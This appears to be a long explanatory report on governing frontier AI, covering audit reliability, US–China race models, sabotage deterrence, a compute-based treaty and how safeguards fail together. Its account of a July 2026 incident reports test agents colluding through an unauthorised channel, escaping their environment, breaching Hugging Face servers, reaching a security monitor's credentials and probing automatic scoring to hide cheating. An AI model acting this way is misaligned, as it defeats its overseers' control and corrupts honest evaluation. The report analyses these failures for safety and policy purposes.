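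Gujarat's remedy applies less well to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and random assignment might send a company the least qualified of them. Developers would also object to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses worked because a technician could return to a plant and check the auditor's reading with an instrument, but AI auditors have no such instrument for misalignment.

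An audit's sensitivity is the chance that the auditor finds a problem multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports a problem once found. The system in Gujarat failed because auditors didn't report problems they could easily find, so changing their incentives could achieve a lot. With AI, even honest auditors may not find the problem. If they find half of the dangerous models and report 90% of those, sensitivity is 45%, and perfect independence would raise it only to 50%. AI auditors should still copy the repeat measurements used in Gujarat. A second team could re-examine a random part of the first team's material, which would reveal carelessness as well as dishonesty.

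### Levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in depth that readers need to know what sort a company has passed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation instead of mainly describing a particular system.

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all of the most capable AI.
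- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

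METR's October review, which was based on the company's own report, would rank near the bottom of this scale. Its new arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. Neither could rule out that a determined company had hidden something important. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit from demand for audits. However, they also ask for a body to accredit auditors and penalise bad ones.

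The levels rank audits by access and thoroughness, which should be related to sensitivity but do not measure it. Researchers could measure sensitivity by planting hidden flaws in models during training and counting how many the auditors find, but they would need many models for a precise estimate. If auditors found nine flaws out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. With the prior and false-alarm rate used above, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous could then be anywhere from almost zero to 5%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

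### The case for internal audit

Outside auditors work with a company only temporarily, and much of the information they need is confidential. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should also have a permanent internal team to check how well the company manages risk. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors.

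Schuett's model is common in banking. The staff who build and sell products are the "first line" and are responsible for the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists, the "second line", support and challenge them. Internal auditors, the "third line", examine whether the other two are doing their jobs. Board members work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer used a flawed method to estimate that the risk is low, the head of internal audit could warn the board. Whistleblowers could also take their concerns to the internal auditors.

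An internal audit team can work all year and doesn't have to negotiate for access. It might have checked in June whether the search for security incidents covered every test with an internet connection, without waiting for METR to ask for the files. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that management can gain too much influence over it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have it. Schuett found no study of its benefits and limitations at the leading AI developers.

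Internal audit reports go to the board, so the public gains little from them directly. Internal audit is therefore a poor substitute for outside audit, but it could make outside auditors' work quicker and more reliable. An outside team with limited time should start with the problems that internal auditors raised and management did not fix.

### Can a weak audit make things worse?

Gyges considers the METR arrangement so inadequate that offering it as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This view reflects a more general worry that a weak audit is worse than none, because people relax when they hear that a system has passed.

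Whether a passed audit is a reason to relax depends on which precautions it replaces. Suppose an electricity company keeps its agent under restrictions that prevent 80% of the harm a dangerous agent would do. It then has the agent audited, and will discard it if it fails and lift the restrictions if it passes. If the prior probability that the agent is dangerous is 10%, the restrictions alone leave an expected harm equal to 2% of what an unrestricted dangerous agent would cause. Replacing them with an audit that has 50% sensitivity raises that to 5%, two and a half times as much. An audit with 90% sensitivity lowers it to 1%. In general, replacing restrictions with an audit reduces expected harm only if the share of dangerous systems the audit catches is larger than the share of harm the restrictions prevent.

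If the company keeps its restrictions after passing, even a weak audit can only help, apart from its cost. An audit does harm when a pass leads the company to relax those restrictions, and an auditor can make that less likely by being candid about the limits of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues did this when they agreed that the risk was low but wrote that Anthropic's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. Readers who take in both points will not be falsely reassured, but a headline may mention only one of them.

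The worry seems justified for audits that end in a certificate, but much less so for those that end in a detailed public report. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit conditions to every finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when those conditions no longer hold. If auditors had cleared the grid agent to read sensors and adjust minor settings, their approval would lapse on the day the company gave the agent control of a circuit breaker.

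## How competition between states changes the risk

When governments compete over AI, the more each fears falling behind, the more danger it will accept from moving too fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that officials who fear defeat could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

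Rivalry makes the other conditions worse. A government in a hurry has less time for testing and more reason for secrecy, which makes audits harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field.)

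Competition between states increases the autonomy and access of AI systems because armed forces that wait for human approval may lose to forces that don't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect militaries to hand authority to AI in a series of small, apparently sensible steps that no government can safely reverse alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the danger to nuclear stability gets too little attention. AI might locate submarines and missile launchers well enough to make a first strike tempting, and faster decisions would leave leaders less time to call each other before responding to a false alarm.

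Rivalry also means that a country that pauses AI development alone risks losing its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### States and companies

A government can slow all of its competing companies at once by passing a law. No authority can do the same to competing governments, so they can restrain each other only through agreements, incentives, threats or force. Even if every American company kept its promises under the voluntary White House Accord, the rivalry with China would remain.

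Competition between companies merges with competition between states when companies cite a foreign rival to argue against rules at home. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The two also merge when foreign spies steal a model, because the company and its country lose their lead together. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that "each company—and country" faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

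### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

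Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The other team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving it a reason to overtake is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

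With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. If the teams are tied, they abandon safety altogether.

Adding more teams can make disaster more likely, and so can giving teams more information about capabilities. Teams that learn they are evenly matched have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates diplomacy. An agreement requires each side to know whether the other is complying, but knowing exactly how close the other is to winning may make both more reckless.

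The results are so bleak partly because disaster can be no worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. When e is 1, both outcomes are worth 0, so a losing team gives up nothing by risking disaster.

### When pausing is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such chance. Four variables determine which choice is better:

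- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty, which makes a lead a less reliable guide to who will win.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state does better by pausing if C is at least:

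- (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1, when its rival pauses
- (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1, when its rival races

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, both race, sometimes even though both would be better off pausing.

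Take two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2. Then B is 0.75, q is 0.5, and the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. Both states race if C is below 0.76 and pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values they are in the Trust world. If C is 1.5, for instance, each state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| **State races** | 0.42 | 0.20 |

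Each state does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. If both pause, each gets two and a half times the payoff it would get if both raced, but a state that pauses alone gets the lowest payoff.

A small lead can upset this balance. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and C is still 1.5, the laggard's threshold rises to 1.57, above C, so it races when the leader pauses. The laggard gains less than 0.01 from racing, while the leader loses 0.27. Lowering W from 1 to 0.97 would be enough to make the laggard pause, so the leader could gain far more than it gives up by credibly promising to share some of the benefits of AI.

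Political leaders have been talking as if W were 1. President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that this belief leaves the least room for an agreement. The article also argues that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. In the model, export controls that widen the gap make the laggard keener to race but less likely to win. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6, a racing laggard's chance of beating a pausing leader falls from 44% to 10%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.6% to 1.4%.

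The exact thresholds are very uncertain. Halving σ to 0.1 raises them from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86 for equal states, and nobody knows the true value of σ or C. "Pausing" in the model is also closer to careful development than to a real halt, because one of the two states still wins the prize.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more attractive. Much of their evidence comes from open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. The views of heads of government matter more here, and in September 2026 Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

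### The case for racing

The strongest case for racing begins with the claim that it can improve safety. A country a year ahead of its rival can test its models for most of that year and still finish first. The Armstrong model supports this, since a bigger lead allows the leader a higher safety level. Safety researchers also need advanced models to study, and may soon need them as research assistants.

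The second argument is that an authoritarian state could win. If the first state to control AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other state, an authoritarian winner could end free elections permanently and far beyond its borders. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces the recent urgency to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose r1 model convinced many Americans that China could match the best US models. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt partly for this reason. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

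Someone can accept both arguments and still support strict safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, so it could accept some delay and still stay ahead.

### Why racing may backfire

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this case for the sake of argument but still conclude that racing is against a state's own interest. They describe the choice with payoffs that only rank the outcomes, and they revise these payoffs twice.

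| Outcome for a state | As advocates of racing see it | With the full risks of a mutual race | With a less decisive victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. The first revision reflects dangers that better alignment research alone would not remove, such as a preventive war or the misuse of an obedient AGI. Reducing them takes laws, treaties and public debate, which no AI model can speed up much.

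The second revision reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. Dominating a rival might require AI that is many generations ahead, and such a lead would be hard to keep, since a rival that steals the leading model catches up at once. On a five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 protects against the best-resourced government hackers.

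In the last column, racing is no longer better if the rival holds back. But if a solo victory is valued even slightly above 3, racing is better again, as its advocates claim. Racing also remains the better response to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argued in 2025 that neither public statements nor known investments showed that China was racing to AGI, and that an American sprint could prompt it to start.

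Their reply seems strongest against the first argument for racing. A lead provides time for safety only if the leader eventually slows down, and a state that keeps its lead by cutting precautions has already used up that time. The fear of an authoritarian victory is harder to answer, because it does not depend on the race being safe. But that fear also gives the leader a reason to seek an agreement while it is still ahead.

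### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. If a state seems close to building AI that could dominate its rivals or escape control, the rivals sabotage the project. Because states expect this, they don't try to build such AI. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading powers.

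The attacks would escalate in stages. A state would begin with espionage, then covertly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack data centres or their power supplies with cyberweapons. If that failed, it could bomb the data centres and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent misunderstandings, states would explain these stages to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

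Deterrence, unlike a voluntary pause, doesn't require states to trust each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss voluntary pauses because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

The main objection is that deterrence could start the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may help defenders fix software flaws and monitor their staff, making covert sabotage much harder. A frightened government would then have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre it had misidentified. If the chance of such a mistake were 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18%. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with fewer chips, until there was no large data centre to attack.

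Neither side treats deterrence as a permanent solution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might provide valuable time, but they cannot tell whether it would make nuclear war more likely than a race would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the standoff to push states towards inspections, because a state that can show its project is harmless has less reason to fear sabotage.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

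Anthropic has shown modest restraint without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

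The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of its length. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining is on hold, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company follows it throughout a period of rapid progress.

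Outsiders cannot confirm any of the dates, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. The blog also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and accepts that something probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's shares, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day because a stock index was adding the company.

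Preventing theft may matter more than the days gained, because stolen weights could erase a 6-to-12-month lead overnight. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a country can reduce the risk alone. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than the American lead, he thinks it would require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei puts more weight on domestic rules. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly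 reduce the risk, and a lead of 6 to 12 months would provide one year at most. By his own figures, the United States would probably need China's cooperation to get the time he wants.

### The US–China talks

Neither government welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. Trump rejected it, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

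However, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either side builds.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the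 talks. As of early December, the two sides have a way to communicate and one or two shared phrases, but no published limit that either could accuse the other of breaking.

### A draft treaty and its verification

A binding limit would have to cover something inspectors can observe. According to The New Indian Express, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

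Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore base their draft treaty on chips and computation. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

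Verification would have three parts. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Inspectors with physical access would then check that the chips run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

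Under the chip limit, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, but could pass 10²² in two weeks. The chip limit would therefore do much more to prevent large secret runs than small ones.

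Better algorithms would weaken that protection. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years the hidden cluster could train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today in six months instead of four years. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban may be the hardest part to enforce, because an idea for an algorithm has no physical size or electricity use to detect.

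Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and forgoing useful AI, and that it could expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and propose building up to the treaty in stages. They expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years, so a treaty between only the United States and China would not be enough.

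The AI Futures Project has its own plan for a joint pause of a couple of years, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says reads a bit like a fairy tale. The sceptics have a point that such a pause is unrealistic today, but governments can develop ways to count and monitor chips before they agree on any limit. If they wait for a crisis to start, they may have to choose between a treaty they cannot verify and no treaty.

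## How the conditions combine

An electricity company that wants a safer grid agent could reduce the agent's autonomy, narrow its access or pay for a better audit. Which of these helps most depends on how the conditions combine.

### Adding, multiplying and the weakest link

Suppose the company scores each condition from 0 (no danger) to 1 (the worst case). Its agent scores 0.8 for autonomy, 0.5 for access and 0.2 for audit weakness, the share of dangerous systems that auditors would miss. Adding the scores gives 1.5, multiplying them gives 0.08, and a weakest-link rule, which takes the worst score, gives 0.8. These results are on different scales, but the company can halve one score and compare how far each result falls.

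| Score the company halves | Adding | Multiplying | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (0.8 to 0.4) | −27% | −50% | −38% |
| Access (0.5 to 0.25) | −17% | −50% | 0% |
| Audit weakness (0.2 to 0.1) | −7% | −50% | 0% |

Adding risks makes sense when each cause can do harm on its own. If either an error by the agent or a break-in by an intruder can make the grid fail, and both are unlikely, the chance that at least one happens is close to the sum of their chances. In *CENTRY*, a proposed method for monitoring the risk of an AI system while it runs, Banerjee and Raju (2026) add up the risks from the system's data, hardware and models. They call this a first approximation because the three interact. If a flawed dataset is dangerous only in combination with a particular model, the sum has no separate term for that danger, so it has to be split between the data and model terms.

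Multiplying works for harm that happens only when several things go wrong together, such as a wrong command that an engineer overlooks and the control software accepts. Halving any of the three chances halves the risk, so the company should start with whichever is easiest to halve. Each improvement also means the next one lowers the total by less. In the example, halving autonomy takes 0.04 off the total, but only 0.02 if the company has already halved access.

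The weakest-link rule fits cases where an intruder can look for the easiest way in. While one server remains unpatched, better protection elsewhere achieves little. Under this rule, any money the company spent on access would be wasted until it had brought autonomy below 0.5.

A real deployment may need all three rules. An intruder picks the weakest of several entry points and then has to get past several safeguards in turn. The resulting risk adds to the risk of accidents.

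### Why each pathway needs its own function

Sienicki and Sienicki write a separate function for each of four pathways to catastrophe:

- Autonomous misalignment: f(C, A, X, P, S, Mₐ, W)
- Misuse: f(C, X, Mᵤ, W)
- Organisational failure: f(C, X, O, W)
- Competitive deployment: f(C, X, D, W)

C is capability, A is autonomy, X is access to outside systems and W is the weakness of safeguards and governance, including poor audits. P is persistence, or how long a system can keep operating, and S is its strategic competence. Each of the remaining letters applies to only one pathway: Mₐ is the degree of misalignment, Mᵤ is the severity of the misuse, O is the organisation's vulnerability and D is competitive pressure. Each f is a different function, whose exact form Sienicki and Sienicki leave open. They also leave open how the four results combine, because the pathways overlap. For example, competition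 can weaken safeguards, and a criminal can use an autonomous agent.

They reject multiplying all these factors together because one zero would make the whole risk zero. A single action can do lasting damage even if the system never runs again, so zero persistence does not guarantee safety. A failure may also involve no strategy, and a system without tools can cause harm through people who act on its answers. The electricity company's drafting assistant has no access to anything, so multiplying the factors would give it a risk of zero, even if it could help someone poison people.

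Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in all four functions, while autonomy appears in only one. An operator who doesn't know which pathway is most dangerous therefore gets the broadest protection from narrowing access and strengthening safeguards. This is only a rough guide, because Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a factor missing from a function may still matter.

They also give an example of a formula in which conditions can reinforce each other without any of them being essential:

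ρ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here ρ is the risk score for one pathway, each z is a condition, each bᵢ is the weight of one condition, and each bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of two conditions together. For example, suppose autonomy and access are each absent (0) or present (1), b₀ is −6, and each condition has a weight of 1. If the two conditions have no extra effect together, the score is 0.2% when both are absent, 0.7% when one is present and 1.8% when both are. Each condition multiplies the score by about 2.7, so the formula behaves much like a product, except that the score is never exactly zero.

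If the combination has an extra weight of 4, the score with one condition present is still 0.7%, but with both it rises to 50%. A company that tested a highly autonomous agent without access, and then a closely supervised agent with full access, would find almost nothing wrong in either test. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### When safeguards fail together

Layers of safeguards look very reliable when their failure rates are multiplied together. Suppose the grid agent has three safeguards: an engineer who approves its commands, software that blocks commands outside fixed limits, and a monitor that raises an alarm. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

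But suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all three. That cause occurs one time in 20, so all three fail together at least that often, 50 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and even a rare shared cause can greatly raise the chance that all three safeguards fail together.

| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause | All three fail | All four fail, if the company adds another |
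|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 510 | 1 in 910 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

In the last row, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Eliminating every failure that affects only one safeguard would not help much either, but halving the chance of the common cause would halve the risk.

Competition can be such a cause. A company afraid of losing to a rival may shorten the engineer's training, loosen the software limits and postpone work on the monitor, all in the same month. Something similar can happen across an industry. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI developers and regulators could weaken together, because the pressure that penalizes caution also tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules. When states compete, a government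 may share its companies' reasons to hurry, so the regulator is no longer an independent check on them.

Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on a single vendor. If one AI model runs the agent, summarises its requests for the engineer and reads its logs for the monitor, a blind spot in that model can defeat both human approval and monitoring. The software limits would still hold if they were ordinary code that the agent could not change. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that an operator learns less from counting protective layers than from checking what those layers depend on.

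Safeguards that start out independent may not stay so. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) find that routine variations in how people work can gradually erode this independence. For example, an engineer who has learned to trust the monitor may start to approve everything it doesn't flag. The company still has two safeguards on paper, but the engineer now misses whatever the monitor misses.

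### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues argue that once enough dangerous conditions come together, society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat sooner or later. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities will keep growing, including those that could help a system escape human control.
2. Companies and governments will gain more and more by giving AI wide access and permissions in high-stakes settings, and will eventually relax their restrictions. A sufficiently capable system might also get round the restrictions itself.
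3. Some system will then have, or be able to obtain, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. This is the state of vulnerability.
4. The catalyst is a malfunction, which can be misalignment or an ordinary failure. Some early GPT models, for instance, explained the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated, very rare string of letters. Even if researchers solve misalignment, nobody can prove in advance that no ordinary failure will occur.
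5. Every change to a system or its deployment brings a new chance of such a failure, so one will eventually lead to a loss of control.

The harm could be delayed because a system spends months gathering resources or because safeguards hold it back, perhaps without anyone knowing why nothing has happened yet. Stix and colleagues call this "suspended" loss of control and want society to keep it suspended indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. They describe the argument as theoretical and don't assign it a probability.

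The first two steps fit recent experience. Capabilities have grown quickly, and the Pentagon now runs commercial AI on classified networks. But relaxing restrictions isn't inevitable everywhere. Stix and colleagues say that nobody should give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits, and in saying so they assume that governments can sometimes resist the pressure.

The link between steps 3 and 4 is weaker. Malfunctions are certain to occur, but most are harmless. Suppose AI systems in high-stakes settings malfunction 1,000 times a year. If one malfunction in 10,000 leads to a loss of control, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 63%. If one in a million does, the chance is 1%. Stix and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the state of vulnerability as one in which a malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control. This definition makes step 4 much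 easier to accept, but makes it harder to show that society will ever reach such a state.

Step 5 depends on whether the risk persists. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century and eventually approaches certainty. If the risk starts at 1% but better safeguards cut it by a tenth every year, the total risk never reaches 10%. The argument therefore holds only if the gap between capability and control remains.

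The conclusion also covers very different outcomes. On the scale Stix and colleagues use, a serious loss of control ranges from about $1.4 billion of damage to human extinction. At least one event at the lower end seems quite likely eventually. The same reasoning supports a prediction of extinction much less, because extinction would require every attempt to contain the system to fail. The argument is a good reason to plan for malfunctions, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely a disaster is in the next ten years.

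### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach resulted from a combination of conditions.

The agents were highly capable. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that led the effort (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had given them a series of cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible, and let some of the agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. The agents behaved worst when a problem looked impossible and they had a large reasoning budget.

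METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. With so many agents trying, one was likely to find a way past a restriction even if each had little chance alone. Because they shared what they learned, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

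The models were in an internal test, so they ran without the protections that OpenAI builds into its public products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that training had made matters worse by sometimes rewarding models for completing tasks in unintended ways.

OpenAI missed several warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed one agent using the unauthorised channel and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

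Detection then took far too long. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, 12 days after the main attack began and 23 days after the June alert.

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They had also entered part of OpenAI's network, where they could read credentials belonging to its security-monitoring tool. An intruder who can access the monitoring tool may be able to defeat two safeguards at once.

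The agents' aim seems to have been the main limit on the harm. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating. They were not trying to cause damage, and their target did not run a power grid or a hospital. Forlini notes that the next such breach could hit one. OpenAI says it now watches its agents' written reasoning and actions more closely and isolates its tests better.

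The breach fits the multiplying rule in one respect, because removing any of several conditions might have prevented it. Stopping the test on 27 June would have been the clearest example. But the failures were probably not independent. If staff assumed that an internal test could not affect anyone outside, that one assumption could explain the reduced safeguards, the poor monitoring and the decision to let the test continue.

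The case also illustrates why it is misleading to estimate every risk by multiplying all five deployment conditions. That method would have put the risk near zero here, because the agents had no access to critical infrastructure and nothing in the published accounts suggests that competition between states played a part.

The evidence for the argument by Stix and colleagues is mixed. The agents obtained access that nobody had given them, and the weeks between the first warnings and the attack look a lot like a suspended loss of control. But people regained control, and nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion.

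### What 272 experts expect

One incident can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so researchers have asked experts. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

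The survey covered 24 risks, and participants rated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new AI safeguards and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

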